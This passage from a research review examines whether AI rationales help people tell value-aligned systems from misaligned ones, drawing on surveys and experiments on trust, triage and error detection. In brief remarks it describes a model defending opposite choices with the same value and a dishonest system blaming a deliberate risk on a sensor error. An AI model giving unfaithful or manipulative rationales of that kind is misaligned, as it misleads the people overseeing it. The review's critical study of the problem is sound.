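People with stronger priorities chose no adviser more often. The third of participants whose scores on the competing values were closest together did so in 5% of choices about consulting and 16% of choices about drafting. The third whose scores were furthest apart did so in 17% and 41%. The second group had the most to gain from an adviser that shared their values, and the researchers had built one for each of them. This exploratory analysis suggests that matching someone's values is not enough to make them want help.

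Participants' explanations also raise doubts about whether they recognised the aligned adviser. Of the 95 who explained their overall favourite, 31 said it matched their thinking, values or choices, which was the most common reason. Nine of these 31 had picked the adviser aligned on both decisions and reasons, 12 the one aligned only on decisions, and 10 the one aligned only on reasons. People could apparently feel that an adviser matched them when only its decisions or only its reasons did.

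### What people say they want

Other researchers have asked about reasons directly. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should build systems that reason as their users do, and support this with a survey of 150 people in the US. Respondents read about three hypothetical kinds of AI:

- *Process-hidden AI* can't accurately tell you how it reached its output.
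- *Machine-reasoning AI* accurately tells you how it reached its output, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from yours.
- *Human-reasoning AI* accurately tells you how it reached its output, and its designers intended its reasoning to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

The survey then asked, supposing that all three were equally accurate, "can you imagine any scenarios in which you would prefer Human-Reasoning AI", and 86.6% of respondents said yes.

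This question sets a very low bar, since someone who would prefer human-like reasoning once in her life, for advice on a romance, should answer yes. The descriptions also bias the comparison, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" when accuracy is equal. A more informative later question asked which kind of AI people would prefer in each of 16 areas. A statistically significant majority preferred human-reasoning AI in only five, which included advice on moral dilemmas, allocating medical resources, deciding on bail and military targeting. Many people had no preference for forecasting the weather or scheduling a meeting. So people seem to want human-like reasoning mainly where values conflict, which is also where an evaluator can't check the decision against a right answer.

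Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Most respondents called accuracy essential. Just over a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about a quarter called this very desirable. More than half rated each of the following as essential or very desirable: truthful explanations of how the AI decides, explanations that are easy to understand, and ways to adjust the AI's reasoning.

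Making an explanation more familiar to evaluators can make it less accurate. Keswani and colleagues cite interviews in which many people described deciding by rules with thresholds, whereas researchers often model human choices as weighted sums. A medic might first treat anyone who would die within ten minutes without treatment, and otherwise favour her comrades. If the triage software adds up weighted scores, an accurate display of its weights would not resemble her thinking, and a threshold rule that did would misdescribe the software.

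The survey avoided this problem by stipulating that the explanations were accurate. In practice, an evaluator has to find out whether an explanation is accurate, and language models' answers to users often leave out what influenced them. The survey therefore shows that people want faithful rationales, but it does not show whether they could recognise one.

How much people appear to want reasons also depends on whether a survey mentions them. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) asked 112 people in seven countries an open question about which values AI should uphold when assisting people in areas such as healthcare and education. Only 8 (7%) mentioned transparency, while 27 mentioned fairness or bias and 28 wanted AI to stay subordinate to humans. Open questions miss values that people would endorse if asked about them, and someone who says "fairness" may well expect to see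 how a decision was made, but 7% is still far below the 86.6% cited earlier.

Users of Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions, rated its moral competence highly but criticised it for not justifying its judgements. They considered Delphi trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. They had formed their favourable view from its verdicts alone, so it's unclear whether justifications would have made that view more accurate or only made them more comfortable holding it.

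### Explanations that mention values

People's preferences about what an explanation contains are clearer. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) studied software agents that explicitly represent their beliefs and goals (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM, which has information that they get home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. One day SAM buys them a bus ticket without asking, which surprises them because they usually walk or cycle.

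SAM's full explanation has four kinds of ingredient:

- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available;
- a *valuing*, which says that the bus is quicker than walking and that SAM believes speed matters most to the user;
- a link between actions, namely that SAM had to buy a ticket before the user could take the bus;
- a desire, which is to allow the user to catch the bus.

Participants ranked five versions of an explanation that contained different combinations of beliefs, desires, a valuing and a link. They liked the version with beliefs and the valuing best. Including the valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times as high. Beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and desires raised them by 72%. The link cut them by 69%, but only the longest explanation included one, so people may have been reacting to its length.

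A valuing is close to what an evaluator of triage software would want, because it states which attribute takes priority. It is also more useful than a bare fact for predicting what the system will do next. If SAM puts speed first, it will probably buy another ticket tomorrow, whereas the lack of a bicycle explains only today's purchase.

However, SAM's valuing, that speed matters most to someone who usually walks or cycles, may well be wrong. Such a person might reasonably object that she likes the exercise, in which case the explanation would have usefully exposed SAM's mistake. But she could also find it plausible and accept the ticket. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked whether the explanations were believable, acceptable and comprehensible, but not whether SAM shared the participant's priorities. All five versions also explained the same purchase by the same imaginary assistant, so participants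 had no misaligned assistant to detect.

Explanations may also account for only part of people's trust in such a system. Participants who trusted technology more in general tended to agree more strongly that they trusted SAM because it could explain its actions (correlation 0.46).

### Reading a chatbot's account of one's own values

People can check claims about their own values more easily than claims about a system's values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let 20 people in their twenties check such claims. The participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month, mostly about everyday things, then spent up to two hours examining what a language model had inferred about them.

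In one task, the model answered questions such as "What are your thoughts on wealth?" in the participant's place. Participants saw four unlabelled answers and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One was based on their chats and another was meant to express the opposite of their views. On questions they had written themselves, participants rated the chat-based answers 4.83 on average and the opposite ones 2.27, a gap of 2.56 points. On two questions given to everyone, about wealth and about community versus individual freedom, the gaps were 1.95 and 1.85 points.

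These gaps are large, and of the preference studies, this one comes closest to measuring discrimination. But the answers mixed opinions, reasons and tone. In one example, the opposite persona defends individual liberty in stiff prose ("I would posit"), while the chat-based one sounds like a friend talking. A participant could have rejected the first answer for its style without considering its values. No version gave the opinions without the reasons, so the reasons' contribution is unknown.

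The model also filled in a 57-item values questionnaire for each participant and explained every answer. Its ratings matched the participant's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two sets of random ratings spread evenly over the six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model did somewhat better than this baseline.

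Participants often sharply criticized the model's explanations. One laughed when it cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Another thought an explanation sounded like him but badly overstated his desire for power. People objected to how strong the model rated their values, as well as to which values it attributed to them. A display that only ranks a system's priorities would not show how strong each priority is, so people could not object to its strength.

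Other explanations changed people's minds. One participant had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never talked about it. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But someone can value national security without mentioning it to a chatbot. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine.

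Some changes of mind look like corrections, since at least two participants realised from the model's reasoning that they had misread questions on the original survey. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, five of the 20 preferred the model's chart to the one based on their own answers.

Persuasion and correction look the same to an observer. In both cases a participant reads a fluent reason and moves towards the model's answer, and there is no independent record of her values to show whether she moved closer to the truth. Yun and colleagues therefore treat everything participants said as evidence only of perceived alignment. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values.

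If people can lose confidence in their ratings of their own values, an evaluator who reads a fluent account of a system's values is probably in a weaker position, because she has no private knowledge to check it against. Yun and colleagues recommend adding reasons against the conclusion, a statement of uncertainty and the evidence behind each claim to make explanations harder to absorb passively, but they did not test whether this works.

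### Clinicians and reasons that fit

Even experts may prefer reasons that match what they already think. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Twelve of the 14 said they would trust a tool more if it matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

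The interviewers then showed them cases in which the software had correctly predicted deterioration, together with explanations from two different methods. In the first case, one method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors matched it. The clinicians were mostly untroubled by such conflicts as long as the prediction was right. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse said that she would take any alert seriously, and that it was up to the staff to work out what was wrong.

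This attitude is sensible for a medical alarm. The patient either deteriorates or doesn't, so staff soon learn how often the software is right, and Rahman and colleagues found that explanations matter less as staff gain this experience. The same attitude would be risky for software that ranks patients by affiliation or blame. No later event shows that a medic was right to treat a comrade second, so a record of outcomes can't replace knowing what the software values.

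The interviews also included only correct predictions, so we can't tell from them whether the explanations would have helped clinicians spot a false alarm. Some evidence suggests that experts, too, favour familiar explanations. Keswani and colleagues cite an experiment by Chanda and colleagues (2024), in which dermatologists' trust in an AI system for diagnosing melanoma correlated with how much its explanations overlapped with their own. Such overlap may be a decent sign that a diagnosis is correct, but for a value judgement it's a sign of alignment only if the stated reasons really drive the system's choices.

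### Why wanting reasons is not evidence of judging better

People like reasons that sound familiar and mention what they value, and a system can easily supply these without sharing any of their priorities. In Park and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 appealed to concern for Maya both to recommend going to her party and to recommend staying home. It did this for both values in all eight dilemmas, and annotators recognised the intended value about nine times out of ten. If a system can defend either option by appealing to the evaluator's highest value, she can't use the appeal to predict which option it will choose next.

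People may still want reasons because reasons help. Colleagues' stated reasons are often a fair guide to their later behaviour, partly because someone who keeps acting against them gets a reputation for it. A medic who asks for the software's reasons may be relying on a habit that has served her well with people. It will serve her well with software only if the software's reasons are faithful and she can use them, and her wish to see them is not evidence for either.

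People could even want explanations that hinder them. In the triage pilot, ratings of agreeing and disagreeing systems differed most when people saw no explanation, although the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Tasks with a known right answer allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how many errors people catch with and without an explanation.

People also have good reasons to want a rationale besides judging a system's values. A colonel who must answer for her hospital's triage decisions needs something to show an inquiry, and a patient who doesn't get a kidney needs a stated reason to challenge on appeal. A written rationale can meet both needs even if it doesn't help evaluators tell aligned software from misaligned software.

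## Experiments on justifying contested moral decisions

Evaluators have most reason to ask for a rationale when they think a decision was wrong. Several experiments approximate this situation by having a robot or AI system do something participants may object to and giving some of them a reason for it. The reasons often restore trust. But few of these experiments can rule out that reasons would restore trust in every system, which would leave evaluators no better at telling which systems share their values.

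### Robots that break one norm to keep another

When norms conflict, a robot has to break one to keep another, and some people will disapprove whichever it breaks. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on whether a robot can reduce that disapproval by explaining its reasons.

The experiments compare justifications, which name the norm that the robot upheld, with mere explanations. As an invented example, suppose a patient asks a hospital robot to keep quiet about the pills he has stopped taking, and the robot tells a nurse. A mere explanation would be "I told the nurse because you had missed three doses." A justification would be "I told the nurse because protecting your life matters more than keeping your secret."

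Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when people directly disagreed with what the robot had done. They did more than mere explanations, which suggests that people responded to the norms in the reason and not only to the courtesy of getting one. The researchers replicated the effect, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

It's less clear what people learned from the justification. They may have learned something true about the robot's values and correctly concluded that it was better than its action had made it seem. Or a good reason may soften people's judgement of almost any act.

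The earlier model of triage software, which gives urgency a weight of w and affiliation a weight of 1 − w, shows how both could happen. Suppose the software must choose between an urgent casualty and a comrade, and it picks the urgent casualty only if w is above 0.65. A medic with w = 0.7 would treat the urgent casualty, but programs with w = 0.6 and w = 0.1 would both pick the comrade. She disagrees with both programs' choices, though the first has almost the same priorities as she does, while the second gives urgency little weight. Both could truthfully display "Loyalty to a comrade outweighed urgency here."

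If the medic's trust recovers after she reads this justification from the software with w = 0.6, she has judged it well, since they only disagreed about a close call. If her trust recovers just as much for the software with w = 0.1, the justification has misled her. To find out which happens, researchers would have to show people the same objectionable act by two systems whose priorities the researchers knew, and check whether a justification restores more trust in the system whose priorities are closer to the participants' own. Comparing one robot's act with and without a justification can't show this, however many people take part.

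Justifications could even make evaluators worse at telling aligned robots from misaligned ones. A robot that acts as people would has lost little of their trust, so justifications would mostly raise the ratings of robots that people disagree with. The triage pilot found hints of this, but its estimates were imprecise.

The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the specific act but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. This seems plausible, and it would explain how trust can recover even when people still disagree with the decision. But robots with very different priorities could have this competence. For example, a robot that always puts secrecy before safety could give a well-worded justification showing that it knew exactly which norms were at stake.

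### Admitting a choice and admitting a mistake

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) measured trust in a partner's competence separately from trust in its priorities. Participants carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The second explanation is close to a trade-off justification because it states both the gain and the risk.

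The researchers measured three kinds of perceived trustworthiness. *Ability* is whether the partner has the skills for the task. *Benevolence* is whether its intentions and priorities match the participant's, so it is the closest of the three to perceived value alignment. *Integrity* is whether it keeps to principles that the participant finds acceptable.

People regained confidence in a partner's ability, priorities and principles when the partner admitted an error, but only in its ability when it admitted making a deliberate trade-off. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

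This is some evidence that a respectable reason does not always soften judgement. Participants judged the partner differently depending on its explanation, which makes sense because missing a threat shows a fault in detection, while knowingly taking the risk shows a priority that the partner will probably act on again. A participant who would not have accepted that risk is correct to rate the partner lower for benevolence based on its rationale.

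The result also fits the conclusion about general competence in *The Power of Justifications*. A reason can persuade people that a system is competent while they still doubt that it shares their goals. However, the partner in the military task had led participants themselves into danger, which they may have found harder to forgive than an offence against someone else. An average across participants also can't show whether those who would have taken the fast route themselves reacted differently. They should have if they were comparing the partner's priorities with their own.

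Kox and colleagues' result gives a dishonest system, or its manufacturer, an incentive to attribute a deliberate risk to a sensor error, because that explanation would recover more trust than the truth.

*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared five ways for a robot to explain morally ambiguous behaviour. The robot could appeal to its own advancement, the advancement of others, or what was good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of reason had no significant effect on their moral judgements or trust. It also made no apparent difference whether the robot gave the kind of reason the participant would have given.

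When the robot was in the same room, the reasons still had no significant effect on trust. But people held the robot less responsible for some behaviour when it appealed to what was normal, and those who would have explained the behaviour differently preferred to keep more physical distance from the robot.

The most important result for value alignment is that matching the robot's reasoning to the evaluator's had no detectable effect on trust. If evaluators used reasons to identify systems like themselves, they should have trusted the robot more when it reasoned as they did. Park and colleagues similarly found no detectable benefit from aligned reasons when the advisers' decisions were the same. These null results don't contradict the larger experiments on justification. Ambiguous behaviour may reduce trust in a robot less in the first place, and "it was the good thing to do" is vaguer than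 naming the norm that took priority. But the null results suggest that the effect of justifications depends on something more specific than giving people a type of reason they like.

### Who should decide in a burning building

Trust ratings measure what people think of a system, but an evaluator's judgement also matters when she must decide whether to overrule it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied this decision in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, with 72 people in a simulated firefighting task based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its robot.

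Each participant worked with two software agents in turn to rescue victims from an office building. When a difficult choice came up, such as whether to send firefighters in, the agent predicted how morally sensitive it was on a scale from 0 to 6. The agent made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the rest to the participant, who could overrule this allocation at any time.

The agents made their predictions with formulas fitted to ratings from 54 people. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

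M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D,

where M is the moral sensitivity, R is the number of minutes before the building might collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above it, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, M = 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

One agent handed over decisions above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. The cautious agent would therefore leave this decision to the participant, while the more autonomous one would make it alone. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which people in the survey began to feel uncomfortable with an agent deciding.

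All participants saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The explanations had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of trust in the agents' abilities (p = .25) or morality (p = .26). Participants gave the cautious agent slightly higher moral trust ratings than the autonomous one (5.81 against 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 7), and the explanations did not detectably change this gap (p = .92).

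Participants who saw possible consequences overruled the agents more often than either of the other groups, usually by taking decisions back. With the autonomous agent, they took decisions back increasingly often once the predicted sensitivity passed 4.1. The other two groups took back about as many decisions at high sensitivity as at low.

The extra interventions came largely where the researchers' standard called for them, which is the most encouraging pattern in these experiments. An explanation that only made people suspicious would have led them to take back trivial decisions just as often.

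The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak because it comes from an exploratory chart in which each point summarises an average of about 25 decisions. The overall association between explanations and interventions was small (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 1 is a perfect association). That figure implies about 1,900 decisions by only 72 people, and the chi-square test treats decisions by the same person as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Explanations also had no detectable effect on a combined score for how much meaningful control participants had over the agents.

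The lists of consequences changed participants' behaviour, but the researchers wrote them by hand before the experiment, and the agents did not use them to decide anything. The feature contributions faithfully described why the agent kept or handed over a decision, since they added up to the predicted sensitivity, but they made little difference to what people did. The lists seem to have prompted participants to make up their own minds by showing them what was at stake, without telling them more about the agent. A trade-off justification that lists harms and benefits could help in the same way even if it were unfaithful, so finding such a benefit doesn't show that people understood the system's values.

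The cautious agent handed over 71% of decisions and the autonomous one 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed a difference between them. This supports the case for disclosure. A line reading "This agent keeps any decision rated 5.0 or below" would have made the difference clear, so participants would not have had to infer it during a fire.

### Fair systems and acceptable ones

Unlike people who supervise the system, people subject to a decision usually want to know its reasons so they can judge whether it treated them fairly. Research on this borrowed heavily from the study of justice in organisations, where researchers had long examined how people react to a decision's outcome and to the procedure behind it. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) applied this work to perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions.

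*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) had people rate an automated system for loan applications on statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made." To measure trustworthiness, it had them rate whether, "given the provided explanations", they trusted the system to make good decisions. Another statement was about whether they had enough information to judge if the procedures were "fair or unfair". This comes closer to measuring whether people can tell fair decisions from unfair ones, since someone can agree with it and still conclude that the procedures were unfair. But it records only whether people feel able to judge, and those who do may still judge wrongly.

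To measure whether people can spot an unfair system, researchers need to show them systems that differ in fairness. The kind of unfairness is likely to matter too. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) separates *protected* features, such as sex, from *proxy* features, which are correlated with them. Suppose one lender's software marks applicants down for being women and another's marks them down for working part-time. A display of the weights would expose the first lender immediately, but would expose the second only to readers who knew that women are more likely to work part-time and thought of this while reading. Other readers might see the penalty for part-time work as ordinary caution, and the explanation could make an unfair system seem fairer to them.

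*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group read about how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

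On seven-point scales, trust in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These changes are large, but they look much more like people accepting rulings than judging them well. The general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, 86% as much as the account of the recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. A general account can be identical for a sound ruling and a faulty one, so it does little to help the losing party tell which she has received. Perceived respect also accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, so people seem to have responded largely to the court's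 willingness to explain itself.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 80 because of sound rulings and 20 because of faulty ones, and 60% of each group would appeal without an explanation. If explanations cut the rate to 45% in both groups, 12 appeals against sound rulings disappear, but so do 3 of the 12 against faulty ones. An explanation that helped people judge their rulings would lower the rate among the 80 and raise it among the 20. The Dublin researchers varied the explanation but not the soundness of the ruling, so their comparison can't distinguish between these effects.

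In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", while another said an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Participants also saw explanations as a way to expose biased screening of job applicants. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that to work out whether and how to contest a decision, people need to know what the system is for and how its operators use it, as well as how it works. That seems right, particularly for the lender's penalty for part-time work, where the reader needs to ask why the lender counts part-time work at all.

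Self-interest affects how people judge a decision, even when the explanation is very good. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied the outcome and transparency of AI systems that allocate resources. Whether the outcome favoured participants was the strongest single predictor of how fair they thought the system was and how much they trusted it. A biased system will therefore tend to look fair to the people it favours. Researchers who want to know whether a rationale reveals unfairness would do better to ask people with nothing to gain from the decision, or to compare fair and unfair systems that give participants the same outcome.

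### When the designers become visible

People sometimes shift their attention from a robot to whoever chose its values. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked people whether they could justify various deceptions by robots. In one kind, *hidden state* deception, a robot conceals something about itself, such as an ability to record. Participants who judged this kind offered the fewest justifications and were the most likely to describe someone other than the robot as involved.

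Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested how people judge a robot when its description mentions the engineers who programmed it. They gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash and kill them unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Separate groups judged a human repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves.

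| Whom participants judged | Switching the train is permissible | The train should be switched |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. The 5.6-point difference in the share who thought each should switch the train was not significant (p = .143), although the result is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −2 to 13 points. Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect, lowering the share of people who thought the robot should switch the train by 10.4 points (p = .008) and the share who thought this permissible by 9.2 points (p = .029).

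Mentioning the engineers made people more inclined to follow a rule against killing and less inclined to save the greater number, even though the act and its consequences were the same. Every robot has a programmer, so the mention gave almost no information about this robot's values. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to reflect, unlike someone standing at the switch. The experiment provides stronger evidence that judgements changed than it does for this explanation.

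The wording changes which system counts as aligned, rather than causing a general shift in judgement. If fewer people think the robot should switch the train after reading about the engineers, more think it should not, so a robot that left the train alone would match more people's judgement. A rationale that reads "The manufacturer gave unit membership a weight of 0.2" might therefore be judged differently from one that reads "Unit membership: weight 0.2", although both disclose the same priority.

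Chen and Xie point out that anyone who measures alignment has to choose a standard, which could be how a person ought to act, how a machine ought to act in the same situation, or how a designer ought to program the machine. These can differ. On the mine train, 73.1% thought the repairman should switch the train, but only 65.3% thought the engineers should program a robot to do so, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .058). Chen and Xie also cite research by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) on scarce resources, in which people were more likely to prefer fairness over the greatest total benefit when an AI was deciding than when a human was.

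In the Moment bases its alignment scores on a medic's own triage choices. A medic might favour a comrade herself but not want software to do so. She would then reject the system with the highest score, and her low rating would look like a failure to tell well-aligned systems from poorly aligned ones. Researchers could check for this by asking half of the medics what they would do in each triage case and the other half what the software should do.

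## Experiments with a known right answer

The medic's triage cases have no agreed answer, so researchers can't use them to tell whether an explanation makes people more accurate or only more confident. In tasks with a known answer, they can count how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice, and compare both with how confident people feel.

### Comparing a robot's route with the routes it rejected

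The experiment closest to value alignment is now six years old. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, studied a delivery robot that tries to limit its travel time, its expected number of collisions and its intrusiveness, which depends on how private the areas on its route are. The robot's planner picks the route with the lowest value of

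cost = k₁ × time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness,

where the weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ are its attribute priorities.

To explain the choice, the program takes each of the three concerns in turn and looks for a rejected route that would have done better on it. It considers only routes that can't be improved on one concern without getting worse on another. It also looks for an improvement of some minimum size, because the reader would learn little from comparing two nearly identical routes. It then fills in a template, which for one of the paper's examples would read roughly: "I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking this route instead. However, this would add 0.4 expected collisions. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions."

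This is a trade-off justification, and it is faithful because the program derives it from the same weighted sum that picked the route. It also narrows the range of possible weights. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the robot must treat one collision as worse than 5/0.4 = 12.5 minutes of delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that it also rejected a route with 0.2 fewer collisions that took 6 minutes longer. It must then treat a collision as less bad than 6/0.2 = 30 minutes of delay, so the exchange rate lies between 12.5 and 30 minutes per collision.

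Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people from MTurk. Each participant received a list of prices to treat as their own preferences, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to say whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the other half. Everyone saw the route on a map, with its time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw comparisons with up to three rejected routes.

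Suppose a participant's list sets the cost of a collision at $500. The faster route in the example saves $300 in time and adds $200 in collision costs, so she should reject the robot's route. If her list sets the cost at $1,000, the faster route adds $400 in collision costs, and the robot was right to reject it.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The regression's coefficients imply roughly these results for a typical participant and question:

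| | Accepts an aligned route | Accepts a misaligned route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| Explanation | 89% | 25% | 64 points |

These percentages assume that explanations had the same effect on the odds in both kinds of scenario, and Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Explanations greatly improved people's ability to tell a robot that shared their priorities from one that didn't. Without explanations, people could barely tell them apart, even though they could see the downsides of each route.

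Confidence also rose, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and here the increase was justified. But confidence was a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct. People were about as confident about misaligned routes as aligned ones, although they made more mistakes with misaligned ones.

I would expect a smaller benefit in triage, for two reasons.

The participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, whereas a medic has no exact figure for how much a comrade's pain should count. The explanations also showed participants alternatives that they could not easily have found among the many possible routes. When the choice is between two casualties, the medic can already see the rejected option. Comparisons might help more when the options are harder to see, such as the possible orders in which to evacuate twelve casualties.

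The study also can't show whether the robot's reasons themselves helped. A list of alternative routes and their costs, without the robot's statement about what was worthwhile, might have helped just as much.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues later tested a related kind of explanation in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. They used three planning problems, including a parent's afternoon of shopping, sport and music lessons. Participants chose which goals a plan had to meet, and some could ask why the plan left out another goal. They might learn, for example, that shopping before sport would rule out the music lesson. With 20 people per group on each problem, those who could ask questions tended to find better combinations of goals, most clearly for the parent's afternoon.

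Part of that advantage may come from who stayed in the sample. The researchers dropped 11 of the 50 people in the explanation group for asking no questions, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the other group. The planner also pursued whatever goals the participant selected, rather than priorities of its own. The study therefore supports trade-off explanations as an aid to planning, but it does not repeat the test of whether people can spot a misaligned planner.

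### Accepting right answers and catching wrong ones

More recent experiments mostly test whether people can tell when an AI system has made a mistake. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first version of the paper, they described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. The revised version makes more cautious claims, which fit its results better.

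In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. The explanations made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. The paradox is named after this pattern, though the sample is small.

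In the other two experiments, each group had 20 people and everyone received ten questions. The AI was right on six of them and wrong on four. *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the correct one.

| Task and display | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
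| Logic problems: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic problems: answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic problems: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic problems: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who read explanations recovered from less than half as many errors as people who saw only the probability that the AI gave each option. Error recovery did not differ significantly across the displays (p = .055), but the result is close enough to the usual threshold that the explanations may well have done harm. The bigger problem is that the answers with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those with probabilities came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. Some of the difference may come from which mistakes each system made.

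The logic problems, which came from the US law school admission test, gave the opposite result. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just agreeing more often. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with these explanations, compared with 48.5% with the answer alone and 60% for the AI itself. But people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

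Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. Ease of checking may matter too. A reader can compare an argument with a short passage and notice that the argument relies on something that isn't in the passage, but checking a verbal claim about a visual puzzle requires matching the words to shapes spread over 16 panels.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the same style. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning did about as well as people who saw only its answer. A summary of reasoning may be less useful than an argument written for a reader, but the gain in the smaller study needs replicating.

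### Lay people and physicians judging skin lesions

Expertise should make an explanation easier to check. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both lay people and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then with AI help, or in the reverse order. The AI was right about ten lesions and wrong about two. Its help changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

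| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations from a language model helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points in the first case and lowered it by 6.5 in the second. The AI was right five times out of six, so the net gain was about 2.9 points. The explanations would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

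This matters for value alignment because an evaluator can't assume that five out of six systems share her values. If half did, and explanations had the same effects, the extra deference would hurt her judgements slightly more than it helped them.

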